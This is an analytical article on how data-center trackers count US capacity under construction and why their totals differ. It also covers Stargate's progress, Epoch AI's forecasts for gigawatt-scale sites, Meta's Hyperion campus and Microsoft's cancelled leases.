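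DC Byte and datacenterHawk sell subscriptions to databases of individual facilities, while MSCI sells data on property deals. The construction chart in MSCI (2026) leaves out buildings that companies put up for themselves, so it misses much of what the hyperscalers build.

Energy researchers mostly want to know how much electricity the sites will need. According to Wang's *Data center outlook* (2026), Sightline Climate's software gathers project data continuously and its analysts interpret the results. The firm gives away a summary and sells the project-level data to utilities, developers, investors and equipment manufacturers. Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026) is a paid quarterly report on projects that developers have disclosed.

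Some energy researchers discount announced capacity. According to Data Center Richness, Aurora Energy Research tracks 277 GW of planned capacity and considers whether each developer has built a campus before. In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), Rystad Energy counts 300 GW announced in the United States for 2027 to 2030 and expects 121 GW of it to open in those years.

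SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to technology companies, industrial firms and investors. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the firm's software agents check thousands of county, state and utility websites, some of which still post scanned or handwritten pages, and compare what they find with satellite images. Its staff visit sites and ask regulators for documents that nobody has digitized. The firm does not disclose its full method. Cleanview, which sells a database, uses satellite images to date construction at more than a thousand US data centers and publishes the national totals for free.

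### One campus under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer announces a 1 GW campus outside Dallas with four identical buildings, each with 200 MW of IT power and 250 MW of facility power. A cloud company leases the first two and owns the other two. Three trackers look at the site on the same day.

Tracker A counts only leased buildings, in IT power, once the steel frame is up. Tracker B counts leased and owned buildings, in facility power, once crews have cleared the land. Tracker C records the whole campus at its final facility power and treats it as under construction until the last building opens.

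| Building | Tracker A | Tracker B | Tracker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: open, leased | 0 | 0 | 250 MW |
| 2: steel frame up, leased | 200 MW | 250 MW | 250 MW |
| 3: land cleared, owned | 0 | 250 MW | 250 MW |
| 4: not started, owned | 0 | 0 | 250 MW |
| Under construction | 200 MW | 500 MW | 1,000 MW |

None of the trackers' counts is wrong. If the campus were in West Texas and Tracker A covered only established markets, Tracker A's count would be zero.

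Size thresholds also affect the totals. Sightline leaves out anything of 50 MW or less, including many of the smaller halls that banks and hospitals use.

A tracker's total can triple depending on whether it counts current or final capacity. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency tracks 93 AI data centers with a capacity of 17 GW in September 2026 and about 50 GW once they are complete. The article does not specify whether the agency measures IT power or facility power. The 17 GW lies between Epoch AI's totals for the two at its 96 sites.

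### Why JLL's count is nine times CBRE's

CBRE counts wholesale colocation (space that developers rent out in large blocks) in eight "primary" markets, such as Northern Virginia and Phoenix. JLL counts leased and hyperscaler-owned sites across the United States and Canada. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026), JLL's announcement of its mid-2026 figures, puts owner-occupied buildings at 28 GW of the 66 GW, which leaves 38 GW for lease. It also puts 77% of the total in "frontier" markets, such as West Texas and Louisiana.

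JLL does not publish the split between frontier and mature markets for leased space alone. If 77% of leased capacity under construction is also in frontier markets, about 8.7 GW is in mature markets, not far above CBRE's 7.5 GW. The same calculation for the end of 2025 gives 7.6 GW for JLL, compared with CBRE's 6.0 GW. Ownership and region therefore probably account for nearly all of the gap.

JLL's older reports are not comparable with its new ones. JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (2025), for mid-2025, covered only colocation and listed 7.8 GW under construction. Six months later the figure was 35 GW, because JLL had added hyperscaler-owned sites and more than 40 markets. The reported vacancy rate also fell, from 2.3% to 1%, partly because the larger inventory includes buildings that hyperscalers own and use themselves. JLL recalculated its historical figures to match, so the newest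 edition is the safe source for trends.

The rise from 35 to 66 GW in the first half of 2026 is harder to explain, since JLL announced no further change of scope. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) puts US capacity under construction at 58 GW in November, close to JLL's level. But developers started 11.7 GW in the second quarter of 2026, the most Cleanview has recorded in any quarter. On its figures, they started at most about 23 GW in the first half of the year, while JLL's total grew by 31 GW even after finished buildings were removed. JLL may have found sites that were already under construction, or it may count a campus at full size when work begins on the first building, as Tracker C does.

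The brokers CBRE and JLL also use the word "absorption" differently. CBRE reports 1.5 GW of net absorption for the first half of 2026, meaning space newly occupied minus space newly vacated. JLL reports 25 GW of absorption for the same months. JLL's figure almost certainly includes leases on unfinished buildings, because North America had only 39 GW of finished data centers at the start of the year, by JLL's count, and 9 GW had opened in all of 2025.

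Even one firm's figure for one quarter can change. Munis (2026) reported in March that, according to Wood Mackenzie, developers had added 25 GW to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before. Wood Mackenzie later reported that additions fell 19% to 36 GW in the first quarter of 2026, which implies about 44 GW for the last quarter of 2025. If the third-quarter figure of about 50 GW still stands, additions fell by about an eighth in the fourth quarter rather than by half. Wood Mackenzie may have found more projects for that quarter since March or changed what it counts.

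### Why CBRE's count fell while construction spending grew

CBRE counted 5,994 MW under construction in its eight markets at the end of 2025, down from 6,350 MW a year earlier. This was the first annual decline since 2020. But spending on data centers rose about 18% in the year to October, according to the Census Bureau's first published figures.

CBRE counts unfinished capacity on a given day, so finishing a building adds to the Bureau's figure but removes the building from CBRE's. Readers can use CBRE's data on total supply to see how much capacity opened, and from that work out how much developers started.

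| CBRE's eight primary markets | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under construction at the start | 6,350 MW | 5,994 MW |
| Started (calculated) | +2,141 MW | +2,958 MW |
| Opened (growth in supply) | −2,497 MW | −1,471 MW |
| Under construction at the end | 5,994 MW | 7,481 MW |

The second row excludes projects that developers abandoned. In 2025 developers finished more projects than they started, so the count fell even though they were busy all year.

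Much of the work had also moved outside CBRE's markets. US data-center construction starts were worth $77.7 billion in 2025, up 190%, according to ConstructConnect figures published in Construction Owners. Louisiana and Mississippi ranked just behind Virginia, and neither has a CBRE primary market. CBRE noted that Abilene's pipeline could outpace those of some primary markets.

The slowdown in the established markets was real but short. CBRE blamed permits, zoning and power, and did not expect construction to reach new highs in 2026. GlobeSt (2025) gave CBRE's mid-2025 figure as 5,243 MW, so the count was already recovering by December. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) reported a record 7,481 MW in August, and developers had started more in six months than in all of 2025.

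### From "delayed" to "canceled"

In February, Sightline forecast that 30–50% of the 16 GW due worldwide in 2026 would not open that year, which became the most widely repeated tracker figure of 2026. Only 5 GW of that was under construction, but most of the troubled projects were facing delays at that point, not cancellation. In Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), Wang said only nine of the 777 projects in the firm's database had been canceled.

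The forecast also allowed for a record year. If half of the 16 GW slipped, the 8 GW that still opened would be a third more than the nearly 6 GW that Sightline counted for 2025. Wang told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat 2025.

Accounts of Sightline's findings differed from the first day. Sightline's own headline was that half of the 2026 pipeline "may not materialize". Hiar (2026) wrote in *Data center construction delays grow*, published in the trade publication E&E News, that about a third of the projects would be late or might never be built. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) mentioned only delays.

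On April 1 Bloomberg published an article on America's dependence on Chinese electrical parts that used Sightline's figures for the United States alone. About 12 GW was due there in 2026, and only about a third was under construction. The accounts that followed went further than the February forecast:

- Semafor (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that nearly half of the year's projects were "expected to be delayed or canceled".
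- The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026) turned the forecast into something that had already happened, though the article below it used the word "projected".
- TechSpot applied Sightline's worldwide range to the United States and added "canceled".
- Futurism (2026) wrote that the projects not yet under construction "likely will be" canceled.

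In late July, Patrizio (2026) still repeated the claim in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, but returned to the milder wording "could be delayed".

"Half" was therefore the top of a range for late openings worldwide, not a count of US cancellations. The share that had not started was larger, about two-thirds both in the United States and worldwide.

### SemiAnalysis's rebuttal

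In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that Sightline's figure for capacity under construction was wrong "by multiples". Their evidence was the more than 5 GW they attributed to the two biggest hyperscalers, which covers only sites those companies build for themselves.

This may not contradict Sightline, whose 5 GW covered only sites due to open in 2026. Futurism reports that Sightline counted another 6.3 GW under construction for 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues do not specify whether their total is limited to 2026 openings. Their claim is plausible given JLL's estimate that hyperscalers were building about 14 GW for themselves at the end of 2025, but that figure also includes buildings due in later years.

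Sightline counted nearly 6 GW opening worldwide in 2025, while JLL counted 9 GW in North America alone, which suggests that Sightline's list is incomplete. The investment bank Jefferies estimated 8.9 GW, according to BTW Media. Sightline tracks only projects above 50 MW announced since 2024, so it would miss a campus announced in 2023 and opened in 2025.

Knuhtsen and colleagues also argue that most of the unstarted capacity was never going to open in 2026. SemiAnalysis takes a project seriously once the developer has at least two, and preferably all three, of land control, a defined power source and approved permits. It expects most of the others to open in 2028 or later. Sightline also doubted much of this capacity, but it kept the developers' dates and counted the shortfall as delay.

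Trackers can report very different delay rates for the same projects because they start from different lists. Suppose developers have promised 12 GW for the year, 5 GW is under construction and opens on time, and the other 7 GW has not started. A tracker that accepts the promised dates will report that 58% of capacity is late, while one that never counted the 7 GW will report no delays.

SemiAnalysis cites the stability of its forecasts as evidence for them. Over six months, its forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build for themselves and by less than 5% for colocation, but a stable forecast can still be wrong. The article's text gives the size of the revisions without the gigawatts behind them, and SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data in competition with Sightline. Outsiders can check only its predictions about particular sites. The best public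 evidence for its method is that it correctly predicted that Core Scientific and Nebius would miss their dates.

Another of its examples is much weaker. Knuhtsen and colleagues say they successfully predicted that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026, but they wrote this in June 2026, and the figure was the same as CoreWeave's own guidance. CoreWeave passed 1.7 GW by the end of September, so the forecast looks too low.

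### What opened in 2026

By early December no tracker had published a full-year count, and the partial counts differ in scope. Goldman Sachs (2026) put US additions at 2.2 GW in the first quarter and projected 11.5 GW for the other three, a total of 13.7 GW. To reach that total, developers would have had to open an average of 3.8 GW in each remaining quarter, about 74% more than in the first.

JLL reports that more than 2 GW opened in Dallas-Fort Worth and 1.7 GW in Austin and San Antonio in the first half of the year, while CBRE's figures imply that only about 1.5 GW opened in all eight of its markets over the same period. CBRE's total inventory for Dallas-Fort Worth, including older buildings, is 1.4 GW, less than JLL says opened there in those six months. Most of JLL's new capacity around Dallas must therefore be outside CBRE's scope, probably in buildings that hyperscalers own.

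On this evidence, 2026 is very likely to beat 2025, as Wang predicted, and building did not collapse. It is still unclear whether 30–50% of Sightline's 2026 capacity is late, because some of what opened in Texas may never have been on its list. Checking the forecast would mean following the roughly 140 projects by name, and Sightline sells that list to clients.

### How often projects slip

Published rates of delay range from about a quarter to more than half, partly because trackers use different tests. Sightline found that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 slipped, and Latitude Media describes them as spilling over into 2026. Wang gives 26% as a share of capacity, but the two shares would match only if late projects were of average size. Another 10% of projects quietly moved their dates. JLL's figure is much higher, with more than half of 2025 projects running at least three months late.

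Both rates can be right. Suppose 12 projects are due in one year, one at the end of each month, and every one is exactly three months late. The nine due by the end of September still open within the year, but the last three do not. A tracker that counts projects still unopened at the end of December finds that 25% have slipped, while a tracker that counts delays of at least three months finds that 100% have.

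Rystad Energy's discounts depend on how far away the opening date is.

| Planned opening | Announced | Rystad expects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 109 GW | 72 GW | 66% |
| 2029–30 | 191 GW | 49 GW | 26% |

The first row is the difference between Rystad's four-year totals and its figures for 2029–30. About half of the capacity planned for 2027–28 is already under construction or has a roof, which partly explains the firm's confidence in it. Even so, Rystad expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the capacity it counts on for those years past its planned year. Applying a single discount to a whole pipeline would understate capacity in the near years and overstate it in the later ones.

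Wang says delays are most pronounced among smaller and newer developers, which supports Aurora's practice of looking at track records. Experienced companies also run late. QTS, a large developer, has announced nearly 5 GW of projects since January 2024, and about a quarter of that was still under construction in early 2026, though the company had committed to opening it by the end of 2025. That delay is easy to measure because QTS publishes the status of each project. Amazon, Meta and the companies behind Stargate do not share their timelines, so trackers have to infer their delays from permits and images.

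## Announced megaprojects and what has been built

Stargate is a program to build AI data centers for OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank launched it at the White House in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the venture intended to invest $500 billion over four years and would start deploying $100 billion "immediately". By July OpenAI was describing the same commitment as $500 billion for 10 GW.

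### Stargate after almost two years

In July 2025 OpenAI said it had over 5 GW "under development", counting the Abilene campus and a new agreement with Oracle for 4.5 GW. No building at Abilene was fully running until late September. That month the partners announced five more sites, bringing the planned total to nearly 7 GW including projects with CoreWeave. SoftBank (2025) said they were on course to secure the full 10 GW by the end of the year. "Securing" capacity can mean signing for land, power or a building that nobody has started. For one of the five sites, the only public location was "the Midwest" until October, when OpenAI said it was in Wisconsin.

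A seventh site, in Michigan, followed. The planned figures below are for facility power and come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (April 2026).

| Site | Planned | Running in late 2026 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 0.9 GW confirmed, 1.2 GW estimated | Oracle had delivered six of eight buildings by September |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | None | Roofing under way on the first building in April |
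| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | 2.2 GW | None | Buildings nearly complete in October, but without power |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Probably none | First building due for handover by October |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Probably none | Foundation work in February |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Probably none | Foundation work in March |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Probably none | Some cleared land in February |

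"Probably none" is an inference from the state of each site in early 2026. Milam County had the best chance of opening early, but Epoch usually allows six months between a Texas building's completion date and full operation. On that schedule, Milam County's first building would be fully operational in spring 2027.

Almost halfway through its four-year schedule, Stargate had 9–12% of its promised 10 GW running, or 6–8% if the 10 GW refers to IT power. Vantage, the developer at Shackelford County, lists the campus's capacity as 1.4 GW of IT power. Epoch used that figure to estimate the 2.0 GW in the table.

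A low share at the halfway point is normal for projects that take two or three years to build. The schedule for the rest is a bigger concern, because in April Epoch expected five of the sites, totaling 8.1 GW, to be complete only in the last quarter of 2028, and the four years end in January 2029. Some of their buildings should open earlier, but a delay of a few months at the end would miss the deadline.

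Vantage promised to hand over the first building in Shackelford County in late 2026. A filing with the Texas licensing department gives February 2027 for the end of construction, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for installation and testing, giving a date of August 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects completion at Project Jupiter in the last quarter of 2028, over a year after Oracle's date.

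The promised $500 billion is harder to check than the gigawatts. Epoch estimates that Abilene cost $31.2 billion, about 6% of the total. The promise works out to $50 billion per gigawatt, well above Epoch's usual $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and on-site power plants may explain part of the difference. Crusoe's chief executive has said that its data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. A typical building without chips costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt. Adding Epoch's $26 billion for servers and networking to Crusoe's figure gives about $45 billion per gigawatt.

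### Five forecasts of a gigawatt

In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast the month in which each of five US sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. It based the forecasts on satellite images, permits and company statements, so they are a fair test of what outsiders can predict when construction is well advanced.

Epoch's newer pages give IT power, which the table converts to total facility power. It uses Epoch's default ratio of 1.2 for the Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites and 1.4 for Colossus 2. For Abilene, it uses 1.43, the ratio implied by Epoch's figures for that site.

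| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Latest IT power | Facility power | 1 GW reached | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.24 GW | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1.74 GW | By mid-June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026, "borderline" | 636 MW | 0.76 GW | No, and no further growth projected | Not applicable |
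| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | 676 MW | 0.81 GW | Projected for July 2027 | 14 months |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.18 GW | Estimated for November 2026 | 4 months |

All five forecasts were too early. By the end of July, when every site was forecast to have passed 1 GW, only New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had done so.

The delays are approximate because Epoch also estimates the opening dates. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center*, expects Epoch's dates for the largest sites to be within three months of the actual dates 80% of the time, so New Carlisle's two-month delay is within the margin of error. New Carlisle's date also rests on indirect evidence, because Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* assumes that Buildings 12–16 took as long to open as earlier buildings had from a similar state. Cleanview's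 separate analysis of satellite images also estimates that the campus passed 1 GW in March.

The evidence for Colossus 2 is better because SpaceX listed the site's chips and their power in its IPO filing. It described two clusters of about 110,000 chips each, drawing 210 MW and 220 MW, and an expansion of over 400 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the expansion to June and finds that the cooling equipment and turbines on the site could support it. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the site's generating capacity in May at about 1.3 GW, almost exactly what the June estimate would need. Epoch AI's November ranking had New Carlisle as the largest AI data center, but Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 from 946 to 1,246 MW, which puts it first.

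Epoch AI's forecast for Fayetteville was wrong about both size and date. Its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists all four of Microsoft's buildings as running since June 2026, three months later than forecast, with a total of only 636 MW of IT power. Even if the site drew 1.4 times its IT power, it would use only 0.89 GW. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, which the developer QTS built for Microsoft, but Epoch does not know who will use them.

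### Finished tents without power

Prometheus missed its forecast by the widest margin, partly because Epoch AI changed what it counted. In April 2026, Epoch removed five ordinary data centers and a tent from its count after an industry expert explained that they did not hold the AI chips Epoch had assumed, according to its *Changelog*. A forecast that included those buildings would have shown the site reaching 1 GW too early even if Meta had kept to its schedule.

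Power caused most of the remaining delay. Meta houses much of the campus in weatherproof tents, which go up quickly, and is supplying them with power from new gas plants nearby. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* has enough detail to break down the planned 1,022 MW of IT power by status as of August 31, 2026.

| State of the buildings | IT power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 471 MW | 46% |
| Tents that looked finished, waiting for a gas plant | 359 MW | 35% |
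| Other buildings, still under construction | 192 MW | 19% |

Infrared drone video supports the first row. It showed turbines rated at 139 MW running at one of the gas plants, or 69% of the plant's 200 MW capacity, and heat coming from the roof vents of four of the six tents the plant supplies. Both observations suggest that about two-thirds of that part of the site was in use.

Epoch expected enough turbines to be running by the end of November to bring Prometheus to 676 MW. Six of the tents that looked finished in August will get power much later, because the plant meant to supply them is not due until the third quarter of 2028.

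The 14-month delay assumes that facility power is 1.2 times IT power. If the ratio were 1.4, Prometheus would pass 1 GW in January 2027, eight months late. The higher ratio is plausible for a campus that mixes tents, rented halls and conventional buildings.

### One campus, several true figures

Abilene shows that honestly reported figures for a single site can differ widely on the same day. The table describes the campus on July 28, 2026, using Epoch AI's construction record.

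| What is counted | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Final size, whole facility | 1.2 GW |
| Final size, IT power | 824 MW |
| Contracted: eight buildings for Oracle | 824 MW of IT power |
| Buildings with a roof | 824 MW of IT power |
| Substations that looked complete | 1.2 GW of supply |
| Under construction: four buildings still being fitted out | 412 MW of IT power |
| Running, on Epoch's estimate | 412 MW of IT power |
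| Running, as Oracle had last confirmed in April | 200 MW |

Reports that week could have put the campus at anywhere from 200 MW to 1.2 GW and still been correct. The substations were large enough to supply the whole campus, but images cannot show whether they were live, and half of the buildings had no working computers.

Epoch itself made this kind of mistake. Its April article put Abilene's running capacity at 0.6 GW because four buildings looked complete. Five days later, Epoch cut its estimate to about 0.3 GW of facility power, based on Oracle's figure of 200 MW. The revision halved Epoch's estimate of the capacity running across all of Stargate.

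Epoch's later date of May 23 for Buildings 3 and 4 may also be too early. Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, reported in June that they were still not online. Building permits had listed March as the completion date. In March, Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* reported that the last six buildings were due by the middle of the year. Oracle gave no date for the final two in September, so Epoch's November estimate for the full campus remains unconfirmed.

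Milestones can also make a project sound closer to completion than it is. When Crusoe announced that it had "topped off" the eighth building, The Information pointed out that this meant only that the structural frame was up. Contracts cause similar confusion about the progress of a whole program. In March 2026 Oracle said it had finished leasing 4.5 GW for OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). At the time it had two buildings running, with about 206 MW of IT power, less than a twentieth of the leased capacity.

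### Hyperion's 5 gigawatts

Meta has repeatedly expanded its plans for the Hyperion campus in Louisiana, where no computers are running yet. It announced the project in late 2024 at a cost of more than $10 billion, then raised the figure to $27 billion in 2025 and to more than $50 billion in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (2026). The planned capacity rose from 2 GW to 5 GW. Oladimeji (2026), in *Meta Expands Louisiana Data Center Campus To 5GW*, notes that the earlier plan was for nine buildings in phases through 2030 and that Meta has not given a schedule for the larger one.

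Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* specifies 5 GW of IT capacity. Epoch estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt including its computers, or about $190 billion for a site of that size. Meta's $50 billion commitment works out to $10 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch's estimate for buildings, land and utility works alone, so the commitment probably excludes the chips.

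Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 1,632 MW of IT power in January 2028, much less than 5 GW, at a cost of $61.8 billion including the computers. The projection is based mainly on a request for 1.8 GW from the grid and three new gas turbines totaling 2.26 GW. In April 2026, two buildings had finished roofs and at least two more were in progress. Epoch expected the substations for the 1.8 GW to be in service by December 2026, so most of the campus would count as energized a year before any computers run.

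Epoch finds no concrete evidence that Meta will build 5 GW at this site, although its page lists no satellite image later than April, three months before the expansion. Contracts for electricity offer some evidence that Meta is serious. In March, Blum (2026) reported in *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* that the number of planned gas plants had more than tripled. Louisiana's announcement describes an agreement under which Meta will fund seven new gas plants and three grid-scale batteries, and the utility, Entergy, says Meta will pay the full cost of its supply over a 20-year term. A company has much more to lose by abandoning such a contract than by dropping a plan it has only announced. But the contract does not commit Meta to fill the site with chips, and new foundations would be better evidence of the larger campus.

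Epoch forecast in November 2025 that Hyperion's first phase would open in January 2028, and has not changed that forecast so far.

### Why some sites came closer to schedule

Readers can use the five forecasts to compare grid power with on-site generation, and experienced builders with new ones. The table leaves out Fayetteville, which never reached 1 GW.

| Site | Main power supply | Delay against forecast | From first land clearing to 1 GW |
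|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Grid | 2 months | 25 months |
| Colossus 2 | On-site gas turbines | 4 months | 15 months |
| Abilene | On-site gas and grid | 4 months | 29 months |
| Prometheus | Gas plants for the tents | 14 months | 63 months, projected |

Cleanview argues that grid power beat on-site generation, because New Carlisle reached 1 GW before any Stargate site. The delays support this argument, but the building times do not. Measured from the first land clearing, Colossus 2 took 10 months less than New Carlisle. It benefited from an existing building and from turbines that ran without permits and are now the subject of a lawsuit. Prometheus has the longest building time, partly because Meta began clearing the land in 2022, before the AI tents were part of the campus.

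Developers tend to choose on-site power where the grid is slow. Cleanview reports that Ohio's largest utility stopped taking connection requests after demand overwhelmed it. Prometheus might have opened even later if Meta had waited for the grid.

It is not clear that the gas plant at Abilene delayed the buildings. Texas approved the plant's air permit in six days, and the plant looked complete in March 2026, before Buildings 3 and 4 opened. Cleanview cites The Information's reporting that faults in power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days during its first winter, but that does not establish why the later buildings were late.

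The builder's experience is no better a predictor of delay among these projects. Amazon and Meta have both built many data centers, but Amazon came closest to its date and Meta was furthest from its own. Crusoe had never built a large data center before Abilene. It finished the first two buildings about 12 months after their walls started going up, faster than any other project Cleanview has measured, then fell behind on the rest. Sightline's finding that newer developers are late more often is a better basis for a rule because it covers far more projects.

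All five sites had a known user, so a secured tenant cannot explain the differences. The sites all had users partly because of how Epoch AI chooses what to track. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch includes a planned data center only when construction has started and the project has a significant chance of being completed. Speculative campuses that never find a customer rarely meet that test.

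The five sites were also among the most advanced of the 13 on Epoch's list in November 2025, when their forecast dates were only two to eight months away. Well-funded projects that are close to opening can therefore be expected to run two to 14 months late. Rystad's expected share of 26% for 2029–30 is a better guide than these delays to the prospects of a campus with no foundations.

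## Whether cancelled leases and paused projects show slowing demand

Some campuses never get foundations because the company behind them changes its mind. When a large company drops a lease or pauses a site, investors often conclude that demand for AI computing is weakening. In February 2025, for example, shares in the electrical suppliers Schneider Electric and Siemens Energy fell after a report that Microsoft had canceled data-center leases. The conclusion follows only if four things are true:

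1. The company dropped a real commitment, such as a signed lease or a building under construction.
2. It did so because it expected less demand for computing.
3. It did not replace the capacity somewhere else.
4. No other company took the capacity.

Some cancelled leases may show only that one company needs less capacity. Suppose OpenAI moves 500 MW of work from Microsoft to Oracle, so Microsoft cancels 500 MW of leases and Oracle signs 500 MW of new ones. A list of cancellations would grow by 500 MW, even though OpenAI wants as much computing as before.

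### The leases Microsoft dropped

On February 21, 2025, analysts at the brokerage TD Cowen wrote that Microsoft had canceled leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts", according to *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025). Microsoft had also let agreements on larger sites, totaling more than 1 GW, expire and had walked away from several deals of about 100 MW each. The analysts had learned this from suppliers. They first guessed that Microsoft had more capacity coming than it needed. Three days later they wrote that OpenAI was moving work to Oracle and others, and that the overall effect on demand for rented data centers was neutral. By late March they had counted 2 GW of abandoned projects in the United States and Europe, according to *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* (Babu and Lamba, 2025).

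Most of the 2 GW was probably never a firm commitment. The Decoder's *Microsoft downshifts on data centers* summarizes a SemiAnalysis finding that the 2 GW consisted only of non-binding letters of intent. This contradicts TD Cowen's account of canceled leases, but those leases made up only about a tenth of the total. SemiAnalysis gave more weight to Microsoft's freeze on 1.5 GW of data centers that it had planned to build for itself in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 Microsoft confirmed that it was "slowing or pausing" some projects, including a $1 billion one in Ohio (Fortune (2025)).

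Weak demand was part of the reason, but it came mainly from one customer. TD Cowen attributed the retreat largely to Microsoft's decision not to support more of OpenAI's training, and SemiAnalysis added that Microsoft's own AI products were selling less well than expected. TD Cowen found that Google was taking over the capacity abroad and Meta was doing so in the United States. OpenAI moved much of its training to Oracle and Crusoe, and signed a five-year contract with CoreWeave worth $11.9 billion.

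Microsoft declined to comment on TD Cowen's note but repeated that it would spend over $80 billion on infrastructure that fiscal year. The spending figure doesn't refute the claim about leases, because a company can spend the same amount on more chips and fewer buildings, as SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft to do. Microsoft's later behavior is better evidence of demand. Its uncommenced leases more than tripled in the year to June 2026. That month one of its executives, Mat McBride, told a conference that demand was so strong that Microsoft had to borrow GPUs from competitors, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟砸數百億美元捧紅新雲端 如今退出部分建案 轉向擴建自家資料中心*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Microsoft did cut its plans in 2025, but within about 18 months it was short of computing capacity.

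### The pause at Fairwater

In January 2025 Microsoft stopped early work on two of the three original plots at its Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, according to the public broadcaster WPR. The two plots cover 115 and 791 acres. At the time, the company was building the campus's first data center on the third plot, which covers 215 acres. Microsoft said it was reviewing the second phase because of recent changes in technology. It then restarted the work and paused it again by March, this time without giving a reason, WPR reported.

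The project Microsoft paused was a firmer commitment than a letter of intent, since crews were already moving earth, although that costs little compared with building a data center. At the time, outsiders could not tell whether Microsoft was redesigning the buildings or lowering its forecast. The pause coincided with the 1.5 GW freeze, so the company's explanation may have been incomplete.

Later in 2025 Microsoft committed another $4 billion to the campus, raising the total to $7.3 billion (Global Construction Review, *Microsoft green lights second phase of “world’s most powerful AI” data centre*). The first data center was fully operational by June 2026, and a second was under construction next door (Lehr 2026, *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More*). The second is due in 2028. In January 2026 the village approved site plans for up to 15 more data centers.

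The village also says the first two phases are years ahead of the deadlines in its agreement with Microsoft (Urban Milwaukee's *Microsoft Says 375 Workers Hired for Mount Pleasant Data Center* (2026)). Its spokesperson said much the same during the pause, so being ahead of deadlines agreed with a local government is poor evidence that work is proceeding.

In October 2026 Microsoft cut one part of the planned expansion from nine data centers to seven, but the total floor area rose from 5.2 to 5.8 million square feet (Casey, 2026, *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*). Counting buildings would therefore show a 22% fall, while counting floor area would show a rise of more than 10%. Microsoft had not yet put up any buildings on the expansion land, and a village official expected the plan to keep changing. So far the pause has delayed the campus but has not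 reduced its size.

### The expansion at Abilene

In mid-2025 Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Crusoe began discussing an expansion of the Abilene campus from 1.2 GW to about 2.0 GW. By early March 2026 the talks had failed, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Insurance Journal (2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources blamed financing and OpenAI's frequent changes to its forecasts of its computing needs.

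Oracle called reports about Abilene "false and incorrect", but, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, it did not address whether the partners had dropped the expansion. Sachin Katti, who runs computing infrastructure at OpenAI, confirmed that the company had considered expanding the site but decided to put the capacity elsewhere. The partners dropped the expansion during negotiations, before signing a lease for it.

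Crusoe soon found another tenant. Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped it court Meta, because it wanted its own chips in the new buildings rather than its rival AMD's. Three weeks after Bloomberg's report, Crusoe announced that the tenant would be Microsoft. Crusoe plans two more buildings and a 900 MW gas plant, which would bring the site to 2.1 GW (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). It had begun preparing the land by the end of March and expected the first building to open in mid-2027, according to w.media's *Microsoft to add 900 MW to AI campus in Abilene, Texas* (2026).

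Nvidia's deposit is a reason for some caution, because paying to hold a site until a tenant is found makes its prospects look better than tenant demand alone would. But Microsoft's decision to take the site is much stronger evidence of demand than the talks with Meta, which never produced a lease there.

Whether OpenAI replaced the capacity is harder to check. Reuters' *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan* cites a source who said OpenAI would get it from one of the other campuses under construction. OpenAI had about 7 GW planned across its sites, so it could call almost any of them the replacement. If the 0.8 GW comes out of the 4.5 GW that Oracle had already agreed to develop, OpenAI has not added any capacity to replace the dropped expansion.

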